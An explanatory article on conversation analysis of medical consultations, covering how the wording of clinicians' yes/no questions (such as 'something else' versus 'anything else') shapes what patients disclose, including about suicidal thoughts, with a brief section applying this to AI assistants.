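# How an Assistant's Wording Shapes What Users Disclose: Evidence from Conversation Analysis of Medical Talk

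## What is conversation analysis, and what does it study in medical talk?

Conversation analysis is the study of how each turn in a conversation shapes the next, using recordings of naturally occurring talk. It began with the sociologist Harvey Sacks's lectures at the University of California in the 1960s, and he developed it with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. Much of the talk that researchers now study takes place at work, in settings such as courtrooms, operating theatres and doctors' surgeries. In medicine, they study how a clinician's words affect what the patient does next, including what the patient discloses. Disclosure means telling someone something relevant that they did not yet know.

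The medical literature is large but uneven. Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, found 177 studies of primary care published between 1981 and 2022, about two thirds of them from the United States and Britain. Most of the researchers recorded whatever consultations they could get. Barnes and Woods found little research on managing patient risk, but their search excluded community mental health services, where one would expect to find more of it.

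### How a study is done

Parry and Land (2013) describe the usual method in *Systematically reviewing and synthesizing evidence from conversation analytic and related discursive research*. Researchers record real consultations, on video if they can, and play the recordings repeatedly. They collect episodes of one kind, such as clinicians raising the subject of alcohol, or patients resisting a proposed treatment. They transcribe these episodes and compare who does what, in what order, and with which words and movements. Nobody can prove that people talk the same way when a camera is running. Parry and Land think there are good reasons to trust the recordings in the respects that matter, which is plausible for most medical talk. It is a bigger assumption for secrets, since a patient who is wary of telling the doctor something may be even warier of saying it while being recorded.

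The transcripts look odd at first because they include details that ordinary transcripts leave out. A number in parentheses gives the length of a silence to the tenth of a second. Square brackets show where two people talk at once. Colons mark a stretched sound, a hyphen marks a cut-off word, and ".hh" marks an audible in-breath.

Collections can be small. *Does the delivery of diagnostic news affect the likelihood*, a study of when patients ask questions about their results, drew on 30 consultations. Patients asked questions more often in follow-up visits, after the doctor had announced diagnostic news, and the three researchers compared the announcements that drew a question with those that did not. The extracts they printed come from eight visits and are the strongest examples of the link between announcements and questions. This is normal practice in the field, so printed extracts illustrate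 a pattern rather than provide a representative sample of consultations.

### Turns, pairs and preference

A turn is one speaker's contribution before the other speaks or writes. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how people share turns when nobody is chairing the conversation. They settle who speaks next, and for how long, as they go along, whereas the order of speakers in a formal debate is fixed beforehand. Anyone who may have to speak next must therefore listen closely enough to notice when the current speaker has chosen them.

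Many turns also call for a particular kind of response. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an invitation for a yes or a no. Conversation analysts call these pairs of turns adjacency pairs. If the second turn does not come, people treat it as missing and often try to get it. *Being in Place*, a study of the companions patients bring to a first cancer appointment, gives the example of a speaker who rewords a question after getting no answer. A longer run of turns that belong together, such as a question, an answer and a reaction to the answer, is called a sequence.

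Conversation analysis bases its main claim to rigour on how speakers respond to each other. A patient's answer shows both the doctor and the researcher how the patient understood the question. Sacks and colleagues called this a "proof procedure". The researcher does not have to decide alone what the question meant, and can also check whether the doctor let the patient's understanding stand in the next turn.

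In *Conversation Analysis*, a teaching chapter for the US National Institutes of Health, the sociologist John Heritage analyzes a real exchange between a doctor and a woman who runs a restaurant. The doctor has asked about alcohol, and she has called her drinking moderate. He wants a number and tries "Daily do you use alcohol or". They are no more than two feet apart, and she says "Pardon?" She may not have heard him, or she may not have seen why he was asking. The doctor then repeats only "daily" and "or", which would be little use to someone who had missed the sentence, and she begins to answer before he has finished. Heritage concludes that her trouble was with the relevance of the question, because she had just said that she hardly gets out of the restaurant, and "daily" did not fit with that. His argument is good but somewhat less conclusive than he suggests, since people also say "Pardon?"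 to gain time to think.

A person's next turn shows only what they let others see. Heritage describes meanings as ranging from public to private, and the NIH chapter illustrates the private end with a "no" that hides an anxiety or keeps a promise to someone else. From a recording, a conversation analyst can establish how a patient understood a question about self-harm and how the patient answered it, but not whether a "no" was true.

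In conversation analysis, "preference" means that a turn makes one kind of response easier to give than another, regardless of what either person privately wants. An invitation makes accepting easier than refusing, even if the guest dreads the party and the host half hopes for a refusal. Acceptances tend to be quick and short, while refusals tend to come late, after a "well" or an "um", and to be softened and explained. Analysts call the easier response preferred and the harder one dispreferred. The wording of a yes/no question can also make either "yes" or "no" the preferred answer.

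A delay does not always mean that a response is dispreferred. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, examined 195 responses in recorded telephone calls and found that the most frequent preferred and dispreferred responses did not differ systematically in their timing. Dispreferred responses clearly predominated only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more. An analyst can therefore infer very little from a gap of a third of a second, though a gap of most of a second is worth noticing. *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context* (2020) treats such results as anomalies for the standard account of preference and re-examines that account using questions that seek information. Lai and Lashchev (2025), in *Dimensions of (dis)preference in designing polar answers in American English*, point out that earlier work relied on about 200 question-answer pairs,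 too few to separate the various ways of building a dispreferred answer, which may well serve different purposes.

### An invented exchange, line by line

In the following invented exchange, a doctor is working through a list of questions. In line 1 the doctor asks, "And you're sleeping all right?" Line 2 is a silence of 0.9 seconds, written (0.9). In line 3 the patient says, ".hh We:ll, mostly. It's been a busy few weeks, so", and stops. In line 4 the doctor says, "Okay. Any chest pain?" In line 5 the patient starts to say "It's just-" at the same moment as the doctor's "Any", then breaks off. In line 6 the patient says, "No."

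The doctor's note might read: sleeping mostly well, busy lately, no chest pain. Nothing in it is false.

An analyst would begin with line 1, which is worded to invite a yes. "All right" supplies the good answer, and "And" makes the question sound like one more item to get through. A plain "yes" would be easy to give, but the patient doesn't give it. The silence in line 2 is longer than Kendrick and Torreira's 700 milliseconds. The breath, the stretched "well", the "mostly" and the explanation that follow are all usual in dispreferred answers. Line 3 is therefore a yes delivered in the form usual for a no. The trailing "so" gives the doctor an easy place to ask what has been going on.

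The doctor says "Okay" instead. In history-taking, according to NIH, "mm hm" shows that a clinician is willing to hear more, and "okay" shows readiness to move to something else. Line 5 shows that the patient had not finished, since "It's just-" makes most sense as a continuation of the answer about sleep. By line 6 the doctor has asked a new question, and the patient responds to it. The patient may have been about to mention a noisy neighbour, but the analyst cannot know and should not pretend to. Unlike the note, the transcript does show that the patient began to add something and that the doctor's next question came where the rest would have gone.

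### What changes in the clinic

Heritage and Maynard (2006) stress in *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction*, their review of thirty years of research, that people bring their ordinary habits of talk into the clinic. But clinicians ask most of the questions there. The sociologist Candace West found in the 1980s that patients asked fewer questions than their doctors and were less likely to get an answer. Someone who mostly answers has few chances to raise a concern of their own, and must either fit it into an answer or interrupt the run of questions. In an early study of 800 visits to a Los Angeles children's hospital, one parent in four said they never brought up their biggest worry, because nobody gave them the chance or encouraged them to.

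Visits also have a known order of opening, problem presentation, history, examination, diagnosis and treatment, and the same behaviour means different things at different stages. Patients commonly say little when they receive a diagnosis, and the doctor carries on. But when the doctor recommends a treatment, both sides treat the recommendation as unfinished until the patient accepts it, so a patient who stays quiet can push the doctor to justify the plan or even change it.

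Patients' answers go into a record, steer treatment, and show what sort of person is answering. When the restaurant owner eventually said "once a week", she was describing how often she goes out. This left the doctor to infer how much she drank and made her drinking seem social. Heritage's NIH chapter suggests that patients avoid answers like "Twenty units a week" because having the figure ready may make them seem too interested in it. In another of its cases, a mother brings in her daughter on a Monday, a school day, and asks the girl when she "noticed" her symptoms. The verb presents the illness as something that came upon the girl without her looking for it, which counters the suspicion that she made it up. Patients and parents attend to these impressions while answering what looks like a request for information, and they probably do so no less when the subject is suicide.

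### Cases and counts

For a long time, conversation analysts took little interest in how often a practice occurs. *Pain talk in hospice care* gives the traditional reason, which is that calculating a rate requires counting the places where a practice could have occurred but did not, and nobody can list them all. A single clear case can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not that it is common or that it affects how patients fare.

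Other medical researchers had instead sorted everything that doctors and patients said into general categories, 39 of them in the most influential scheme. This let them study large numbers of visits without transcribing any, but it lost the context of what was said. Heritage and Maynard repeat an early example in which a patient asks, "Doctor, am I going to die?" and the coder has to classify the question as either asking for an opinion or showing tension. Small studies of single cases preserve the meaning of such a moment, but a sceptic can fairly ask whether it would happen elsewhere, or whether another observer would interpret it the same way.

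Heritage and Maynard favour counting practices that case analysis has already identified. Researchers first use individual episodes to show that two forms of a question function differently. They then write a rule for telling the forms apart, label every instance in a large set of recordings, and test whether the label predicts the response. For example, patients' answers to "What can I do for you today?" were on average four times as long as answers to "Sore throat and runny nose for two days, huh?"

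The difference is large, but its cause is still unclear because the doctors chose their own questions. A doctor who has already read the symptoms on a chart has a reason to ask for confirmation, and a patient with a simple cold has less to tell.

Statistical controls cannot rule out every other explanation for a link between wording and outcome. In one study that Heritage and Maynard report, Elizabeth Boyd analysed telephone calls in which doctors reviewed, for insurers, whether a child should have ear-tube surgery. When the reviewer opened the call as if consulting a colleague, the odds of approval were three times as high as after a bureaucratic opening, even with other factors held constant. But a reviewer who had read the file and was already inclined to approve might well open more warmly, and the analysis could not adjust for that inclination because nobody had measured it.

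Studies of antibiotic prescribing show what counting can reveal about medical talk and what it leaves uncertain. When paediatricians thought a parent wanted antibiotics for a child's viral illness, they prescribed them 62% of the time, compared with 7% when they did not think so. What parents said in a survey before the visit did not predict inappropriate prescribing. Doctors were more likely to perceive pressure when a parent named a possible diagnosis, such as an ear infection, than when the parent only described symptoms. Yet parents who expected antibiotics presented the problem in both ways equally often. It took counts to show that doctors were hearing a request in wording that did not reliably express one. It is less certain that perceived pressure led to the prescriptions, because a doctor who has decided to prescribe may also be more willing to report that the parent wanted antibiotics.

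To separate the effect of a wording from a doctor's reasons for choosing it, researchers have to assign the wording. Heritage and colleagues did this in a later trial, in which doctors asked about further concerns using one of two questions that differed by a single word. They also had patients list their concerns before the visit, according to NIH. For studying disclosure, this list matters as much as the assignment, because getting more patients to say "yes" is better elicitation only if those patients had something to tell.

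### The assistant's turn

An assistant, meaning an AI system that talks with a user in text or speech, also takes turns. Each of its replies makes some answers easier for the user to give than others, whether or not anyone designed the reply to do so.

In *Designing conversations for the digital age*, Brandt, Hazel and Sideridou studied calls made by Dora, a telephone assistant that Britain's National Health Service uses for routine check-ins, including follow-up calls after cataract surgery. Designers had written Dora's questions as a script, and the speech software turned the commas, full stops and question marks into pauses. In some calls, patients mistook a pause for the end of the question and answered before Dora had finished, and the system did not register the answer. One patient repeated the answer, waited, and was trying a third time when Dora began the next question. Brandt and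 colleagues rewrote the script to remove the misleading pause, which made such overlaps less likely. The problem was timing, and the answers were not especially sensitive, but the design of the assistant's turn determined whether the patient's answer was registered.

A typed exchange has no overlaps, and silences in it are harder to interpret. Preference still applies, and in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, Rendle-Short (2015) studied how people delay a "no" in phone messages. An assistant that receives only the finished message, without its timing, cannot detect that delay. It does receive words such as "well" and "mostly", along with any reasons the user gives without being asked, and it can follow these up or move on to a question about chest pain. A test that scores only the assistant's reply will miss what the user says next, which a conversation analyst would examine first.

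## How does the wording of a yes/no question tilt the answer?

A doctor checking a patient's mood might ask "Are you feeling low?", "Any low mood?" or "Not feeling low?" These are all closed questions, which ask for a yes, a no or a single fact. An honest patient would give the doctor the same information each time, but would find it easier to give in reply to some of these questions than others. "Any low mood?" and "Not feeling low?" are no-inviting questions, because their wording leans towards "no". "Are you feeling low?" leans a little towards "yes".

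### Where the lean comes from

Some of the pressure comes from the yes/no format itself. "How has your mood been?" lets the patient describe their mood. "Are you feeling low?" calls for a yes or no, and someone who feels low on some mornings and fine by lunchtime has to say more than that to answer accurately. *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context* measured how long people took to answer, when their eyes shifted and what they did just before speaking. By these measures, a plain "no" may be no harder to give than a plain "yes", and the difficult answers may be conditional ones such as "it depends". Conditional answers are often the accurate ones in medicine because symptoms often come and go.

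Whether patients give a yes/no type of answer depends on more than the question's grammar. Robinson and Heritage, in *Renewing a social action in US primary care*, examined doctors' offers to deal with "something else" or "anything else" in the visit. Patients gave a yes/no type of answer more than 80% of the time when the offer came in one position, but less than 20% of the time in another, where the same words served to repeat an earlier "What can I do for you?"

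When patients treat a question as calling for a yes or a no, its form matters. Robinson (2020), in *One Type of Polar, Information-Seeking Question and Its Stance of Probability*, studied 289 questions like "Did you go fishing?" from face-to-face conversations in American English. He found that people who ask in this plain, positive form convey that the fishing trip probably happened, so "yes" is the more likely answer. "Are you feeling low?" has the same form.

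"Not feeling low?" is a shortened statement, "You're not feeling low", which the doctor offers for the patient to confirm. A bare "no" confirms it, but a bare "yes" could mean either "yes, I am" or "yes, that's right, I'm not", so a patient who disagrees needs a longer answer. "Aren't you feeling low?" also contains a "not", but it leans towards "yes" because people usually ask it when they already suspect the answer is yes.

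Words such as "any", "ever" and "at all" add to a question's tilt towards "no" because they fit naturally in negative statements. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, note that people say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain". The reverse is true of "some", since people say "I have some pain" but not "I don't have some pain". A speaker can use "any", "ever" and "at all" in the same question, as in "Have you ever had any trouble with your mood at all?"

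A single "any" tilts a question only slightly. "Do you have any brothers?" sounds neutral to most English speakers, while "Do you have some brothers?" sounds odd. "Any" is the normal word in many questions, where "some" would stand out.

Still, speakers seem to choose their wording for a reason. Heritage and Raymond (2021), in *Preference and Polarity*, argue from British and American conversations that people word a question negatively when they think what they are asking about is unlikely. Speakers sometimes broke off and reworded a question to change which answer it favored, which suggests that this mattered to them. They used negative wording when the earlier talk had made a "yes" improbable, when something relevant had not yet come up, or when a conversation was closing and people expected little new business. Heritage and Raymond conclude that anyone who asks a yes/no question can hardly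 avoid indicating how likely they think a "yes" is.

This is good evidence about what the person asking conveys, but it doesn't show how often the wording changes the answer. A patient with bad chest pain will probably report it however the doctor asks.

### Wording questions for the best case

In *Taking the history*, Boyd and Heritage (2006) examined what doctors' questions presuppose when they take a full medical history, as well as which answers the questions favour. "How much do you smoke?" presupposes that the patient smokes, so a non-smoker has to reject that assumption before answering, whereas "Do you smoke?" does not assume either answer. A yes/no question can also contain a presupposition. "Has your mood improved?" presupposes that the patient's mood was bad, and a patient who has never mentioned feeling low may wonder whether their notes mention it.

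Doctors usually word a question so that the grammar favours the answer that means "no problem". Heritage (2009), in *Questioning in medicine*, calls this "optimization" and describes it as the default. The favoured answer can be yes, as in "Sleeping all right?", or no, as in "Any chest pain?", but both questions make good health easy to report.

Doctors have sensible reasons for wording questions hopefully. A routine history covers many symptoms that most patients do not have, and a doctor who seemed to expect each one would frighten people. Speakers tend to be hopeful outside medicine too. In *Probability and Valence*, Raymond and Heritage (2021) separate two influences on how people word a yes/no question: how likely the thing is, and how welcome it would be. Usually both favor the same wording, since people ask about good news in positive terms and about bad news in negative ones. But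 when something is both likely and bad, speakers weaken or drop the hopeful wording and ask realistically. Raymond and Heritage therefore regard likelihood as the more basic consideration.

Doctors make a similar exception. When a patient comes in with a particular problem, the doctor's questions presuppose that the problem exists. Heritage calls this principle "problem attentiveness". A cardiologist would not ask a patient with palpitations whether she had any heart problems.

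That exception applies only when the doctor already knows or suspects that something is wrong, which is a worrying limit for disclosure. If a patient has told nobody about a problem, such as suicidal thoughts, the doctor has no reason to drop the best-case wording. The patient is then likely to get the question that makes the problem easiest to hide.

In InSight+'s *Asking the right question for the patient in front of you*, the communication researcher Sarah White describes waiting for urgent surgery when the anaesthetist asked her, "do you have any heart problems?" She answered "no". During the operation the monitor showed frequent extra heartbeats, which worried the anaesthetist. White had known about them for at least four years, but they were benign and she did not think of them as a problem. She suggests she would have been more likely to say "yes" if the anaesthetist had asked whether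 she had seen her GP or a cardiologist about her heart.

White attributes the "no" to both "any" and "problems", though she acknowledges that she may have been tired and upset. "Any" may have had little effect, since "Do you have a heart problem?" would probably have got the same answer. Her own version of the question asks about an event, so the patient does not have to decide whether harmless extra beats count as a problem.

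Patients can also resist an optimistically worded question. *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID* describes a clinic visit in which the doctor opened with "Everything's good?" and the patient replied, "I wish". But when the doctor asked why, the patient said only that she was "not comfortable". She confirmed that she had an infection, and called it serious, only after the doctor guessed it.

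### One word in 224 visits

The best-known test of this is a trial by John Heritage, Jeffrey Robinson, Marc Elliott and colleagues, *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007). It addressed the problem of patients who come in with two or three concerns and leave having discussed only one. In *'Some' vs 'any' medical worries* (2011), Heritage and Robinson write that, as far as they knew, nobody had systematically studied this kind of preference before they built an intervention on it.

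Twenty family doctors and 224 patients visiting for an acute condition took part. Half the doctors worked in Los Angeles County and half in a midsized Pennsylvania town. Before the visit, each patient listed what they wanted to discuss. Each doctor first saw four patients in the normal way. The researchers then split the doctors at random into two groups. One group asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in ..." Doctors in the second group used the same question with "something" in place of "anything". After watching a short training video, each doctor asked about seven more patients the assigned question, once the patient had explained the main reason for the visit.

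Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when asked about "something else", and 53% did when asked about "anything else". *Managing multiple patient concerns in a GP consultation*, also by White and published in InSight+, gives the figures as 90.3% and 53.1%. Those would match 28 of 31 patients and 17 of 32, and the study's design would supply roughly that many patients with several concerns, so this well-known contrast probably comes from about sixty people.

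The main outcome was the number of unmet concerns, which were those that patients had listed before the visit but that it did not address. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce*, a summary from the US government agency that funded the trial, reports that 37% of patients with more than one concern left the ordinary visits with a non-trivial concern unmet. Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, with an odds ratio of 0.154. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 37% chance corresponds to odds of 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59. Multiplying by 0.154 gives odds of about 0.09, or a chance of roughly 8%, which is 78% lower than 37%.

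The difference between visits with the "anything else" question and ordinary visits was not statistically significant (p = .122). If the question had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. With so few patients, the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

The trial could not show that asking "anything else" was better than the ordinary visits, in which doctors asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether they had further concerns. This is surprising, because over half the patients who had something to add said yes to "anything else". One possible reason is that most patients in the ordinary visits got their concerns dealt with anyway. Those who say yes to "anything else" may largely be people who would have spoken up without it, while "something else" also reaches more hesitant patients.

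Two other results favour "something else". Visits did not get longer, and patients did not raise more concerns that were missing from their lists. If the wording had pushed patients to invent complaints to satisfy the doctor, they should have raised more of these unlisted concerns.

Heritage argues that "any" subtly signals that the doctor expects a "no", which undermines the opportunity the question creates. The trial's results fit this explanation but don't rule out another. People hear "Anything else?" from waiters and shop assistants, usually as a sign that business is nearly finished, whereas "Is there something else?" is unusual enough to make a patient stop and think. The higher rate of yes answers might come from the tilt of "some" toward "yes", from the phrase's novelty, or from both. If novelty matters, the benefit could fade as doctors adopt the phrase and patients get used to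 it.

### The British trial

Leydon, Stuart and colleagues tested the two wordings with 21 GPs and 320 patients in southern England, and reported the results in 2018. John Heritage was a co-author, so this was not an adversarial replication. The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to three groups. One group asked, "Are there ANY other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", another asked the same question with "SOME", and the third consulted as usual.

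The wording made no visible difference to how many concerns patients discussed or how satisfied they were. Consultations averaged 11.6 minutes in the "some" group and 10.2 minutes in each of the others, a gap the authors did not consider meaningful. Checks of the recordings showed that the GPs followed the instructions for 86% of the "some" questions and 88% of the "any" questions.

In the British trial, only nine of the 252 patients with complete questionnaires (under 4%) left without voicing a concern they had planned to raise: three in the usual-care group, four in the "some" group and two in the "any" group. The figure for ordinary visits in the American trial was roughly 15%, if about 40% of patients had more than one concern and 37% of those left with one unmet. A question that removed three quarters of the unvoiced concerns in the British trial would have helped only one or two patients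 in each group, too few to detect in a study of this size. Leydon and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 30%.

The recordings help explain why so little went unsaid. When GPs had no special instructions, 51% of patients raised a further issue, or mentioned having a list, without prompting. GPs also asked about specific problems they knew of or saw in the notes. By the end, only 18 of 144 patients had not discussed an additional concern in some way.

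The researchers' counting method may also have hidden some unvoiced concerns. They compared the number of concerns a patient planned to raise with the number the patient later reported discussing. Someone who planned to mention a rash and low mood but discussed the rash and a repeat prescription would count as having voiced everything. A fifth of patients discussed more concerns than they had planned, so new topics were common enough for this to happen.

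### Other reasons the results might differ

The British question, "Are there some other concerns?", is slightly awkward English, unlike the American "Is there something else?" It is also plural, which might put off a patient with only one small thing to add. The word "concerns" could matter too. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, found that patients tend to hear an early question about other issues as asking for new problems, not ones the doctor already knows about. The choice of noun can also affect how much patients raise. In *Agenda-Setting Revisited*, a study of 407 American visits, doctors who asked for "concerns" got more additional topics than doctors who asked for "questions".

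The appointments also differed. The American patients had all come about an acute condition. Leydon and colleagues couldn't easily recruit enough such patients, so after assigning the GPs to groups, they also admitted people who had booked in advance, many of them with long-standing problems. The groups ended up unbalanced in type of booking and reason for attending, and the study reported only descriptive statistics, with no adjustment for this. The patients were also unusually well placed to speak up. More than 80% reported high health literacy, their GPs had volunteered out of an interest in communication, and field notes suggest that some people declined to take part because their complaint was sensitive.

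Leydon and colleagues add that British patients pay nothing to see a GP. It is unclear which way this would affect the result. Free visits make it easier to save a second concern for next time, but the British patients planned to raise nearly as many concerns as the American ones (1.7 on average, against 1.9) and mentioned almost all of them.

The most convincing of these explanations is that patients had few unvoiced concerns, which would hide the effect of any wording. It isn't a complete explanation, because the British findings cover only how many concerns patients discussed. The most direct test of the tilt would compare how often patients said yes to each question, as the American researchers did. A patient who says "no" to "any other concerns?" and mentions a sore knee five minutes later would show that the wording tilted the answer without changing how many concerns the patient discussed.

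The paper suggests that the wording may matter less than when the GP asks, but its results do not support that very well. GPs in the usual-care group rarely asked about further concerns at the start, yet their patients left no more unsaid than the other patients did. In that setting, there was little room for either the wording or the early question to improve disclosure.

### Beyond the two trials

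The British study was meant to prepare for a full-sized trial, but none seems to have followed. The American result has become a standard teaching example. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a later review, presents it as a comparison of "positively tilted" and "negatively tilted" questions. White reports that doctors like the study because the change looks simple, but she warns that attention to one word can distract from patients' unmet concerns. *Agenda-Setting Revisited* found that doctors asked about further concerns in only 32% of visits, so most visits did not include a question that could be reworded.

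A list of words to avoid would also be too crude. In a British trial of care for people with several long-term conditions, nurses almost always asked patients which health problems mattered to them. One patient, quoted in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result of the 3D*, remembered the question as "Is there anything you want to discuss with me at all, anything?" Despite the words "anything" and "at all", the nurse evidently meant it as a wide invitation. A nurse who has set aside time for the patient's own list, and who sounds as if she wants to hear it, can probably overcome much of the wording's tilt toward "no".

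There is little evidence from other languages. The Swedish and Danish studies that Barnes and Woods review are about how patients voice worries, not how a question's wording affects the answer. In one Danish study, patients often used a lull in the consultation to mention their distress. The contrast between "some" and "any" may not translate. French speakers can use "autre chose" for both "something else" and "anything else", so a French doctor would have to show what answer she expects in some other way.

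The wording of a yes/no question does tilt the answer. Speakers adjust this tilt in ordinary conversation, and it made a large difference in the one trial that counted yes and no answers. How much more patients disclose as a result depends on how much they would otherwise have kept back, which was a lot in the American visits and almost nothing in the British ones. "Something else" is still the better choice for a doctor speaking English, since it hasn't been reliably shown to lengthen visits and might bring out a concern that "anything else" would miss. But both trials dealt with concerns that patients had been willing to write on a form for a researcher a few minutes earlier. A patient who would leave suicidal thoughts off that form has reasons for saying "no" that are stronger than the effect of the word "any".

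## How do clinicians ask about suicide and self-harm, and what do patients answer?

Many people who die by suicide have recently told a clinician that they were not thinking about it. The psychologist Joseph Obegi reviewed 22 studies and found that roughly half of those who died had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before their death, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018) covers 157 patients who died by suicide. Two thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. The charts of patients who denied suicidal thoughts recorded much the same symptoms and circumstances as the charts of those who reported them.

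McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled 71 studies in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* and estimated that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. The figure was 54% among psychiatric patients and 78% in other settings, such as primary care. It ranged from 3% to 100% across individual studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

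A newer review, *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), combined 94 studies of people who had thought about or attempted suicide, including some who died. Fewer than half (45.9%) had told anyone, even a friend or relative, and people disclosed less in speech than in writing online. Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, an article by one of the reviewers, reports that close to 60% of those who died left no record of having told anyone.

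Clinicians' judgements of risk reflect this silence. Britain's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) collects data on people who die by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Its *Provisional patient suicide data (2012-2025)* (2026) reports that services had viewed the short-term risk as low or absent in 81% of these deaths.

Patients who deny suicidal thoughts may be telling the truth. Psychiatric News (2018) describes interviews with patients who attempted suicide after reporting no suicidal thoughts on a written depression questionnaire. Many said they had not been having such thoughts when they filled it in. Ten had used alcohol at the time of the attempt, and several described attempts they had not planned. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, a breach of confidentiality or a loss of autonomy. A better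 question might have prompted disclosure, but only from patients who were having suicidal thoughts when asked.

Clinicians never ask some patients about suicide. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study of people who died by suicide, found that about a third had seen a doctor about a physical condition in the last month of their lives. Most of that group had no recorded assessment of suicide risk.

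Even a truthful "yes" to a question about suicidal thoughts does little to predict suicide. In prospective studies, McHugh and colleagues found that 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of nine years. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency presentations to general adult psychiatry, and only a very weak link between those thoughts and later suicide. Disclosure matters mainly because people in that much distress need help, and clinicians can't offer it if they don't know about the distress.

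### What psychiatrists ask in ordinary appointments

McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, screened recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient visits in Britain. Psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts 83 times, in 77 of the visits. Nine in ten of the patients asked had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the rest had depression. In 2.5% of visits, a patient volunteered that they felt suicidal and the psychiatrist did not follow up.

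All 83 were closed questions. The researchers call them gateway questions because the psychiatrist asked about risk in detail after a "yes" and changed the subject after a "no".

Of the 83 questions, 62 (75%) were no-inviting, such as "Any thoughts of harming yourself?", and 21 were yes-inviting, such as "I mean do you become suicidal". McCabe and colleagues classed "Do you feel life is not worth living?" as yes-inviting but a nearly identical question as no-inviting because it contained "ever".

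| Question | "No" | "Yes" | Narrative response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-inviting | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) | 62 |
| Yes-inviting | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) | 21 |

McCabe and colleagues conclude that no-inviting questions biased patients towards "no", but that yes-inviting questions did not make patients more likely to say they were suicidal. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the rise in "yes" answers from 10% after no-inviting questions to 38% after yes-inviting ones. It makes sense only if the yes-inviting questions are considered on their own. Those drew nine "no" answers and eight "yes" answers, so most patients did not simply go along with the wording. No-inviting questions drew 41 "no" answers and six "yes" answers.

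The claim is wrong as a comparison between the two wordings. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, gives p ≈ 0.006 for the difference in "yes" answers and p ≈ 0.07 for the difference in "no" answers, so the evidence is stronger for the effect the researchers reject than for the one they report.

An even split also doesn't show that yes-inviting questions are neutral, because nobody knows how many of the 21 patients had suicidal thoughts. If only a quarter did, eight "yes" answers would be too many.

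The published tests also include six questions from general practice, so they would not match these calculations exactly. The abstract reports χ² = 7.2 (p = 0.016), but the results section reports χ² = 6.5 (p = 0.013). With the same degrees of freedom, the larger statistic should have the smaller p.

The six extra questions came from 46 recorded GP visits for depression. Two asked the patient to confirm that life was worth living, two were worded negatively, and two were worded to invite a yes. Four of the six therefore leaned towards "not suicidal", much as the psychiatrists' questions did.

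### When patients answer with a story

Nineteen of the 83 answers were narrative responses, in which the patient told the psychiatrist something instead of saying yes or no. McCabe and colleagues report that these answers conveyed some suicidal thoughts. If they count as disclosure, 34% of patients disclosed something after a no-inviting question and 57% after a yes-inviting one. The gap is still large, but smaller than the one between 10% and 38% when narrative responses are left out.

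One psychiatrist began with "Not feeling low?" and the patient's account made clear that she did feel low. The psychiatrist then asked, "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" and the patient said no. The psychiatrist had again used wording that favored a "no", this time for a more serious question, even though the patient's first answer had shown that such wording didn't fit.

In a longer case, the psychiatrist asked a woman the researchers call Mrs Day whether she ever felt that life wasn't worth living. She was crying and said "at the moment I would like it all to stop sometimes". The psychiatrist tried to clarify this and suggested that she might mean turning her mind off. Mrs Day didn't take up the suggestion and went on describing her difficulties for another minute.

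The psychiatrist then said "I need to ask you" and began a question about whether Mrs Day had ever not wanted to live, but changed it to whether she had "ever actually had suicidal thoughts". Her answer began, "I don't really know". The psychiatrist then turned from thoughts to actions, saying "so you've never actually done something consciously or objectively to harm yourself". Mrs Day answered "no", and the psychiatrist said "okay" and moved on to other symptoms.

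The psychiatrist asked several questions to find out what the patient meant, and a psychiatrist has to decide by the end of an appointment whether someone is safe. But the patient's "no" answered a question about what she had done. It remained unclear what she wanted to stop and whether she had thought of ending her life.

McCabe and colleagues suggest that a narrative response can let patients avoid choosing between "yes" and "no" when both answers carry risks. A patient who says "no" may get less care than they need, while one who says "yes" may face intrusive questions, closer observation, a formal mental health assessment or even the removal of their children. Psychiatrists also have reasons to prefer a "no", since a "yes" means a longer assessment and perhaps a referral that they doubt will help. These motives are plausible, but the recordings can't confirm them. Some patients may tell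 a story simply because neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate.

### In the emergency department

McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023) filmed 46 assessments by mental health clinicians in an English emergency department for *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*. Twenty followed a referral for suicidal thoughts and 26 followed self-harm, which means injuring or poisoning oneself, whatever the intent. These clinicians therefore had a particular reason to suspect suicidal thoughts, which a psychiatrist in the outpatient clinics might not have had.

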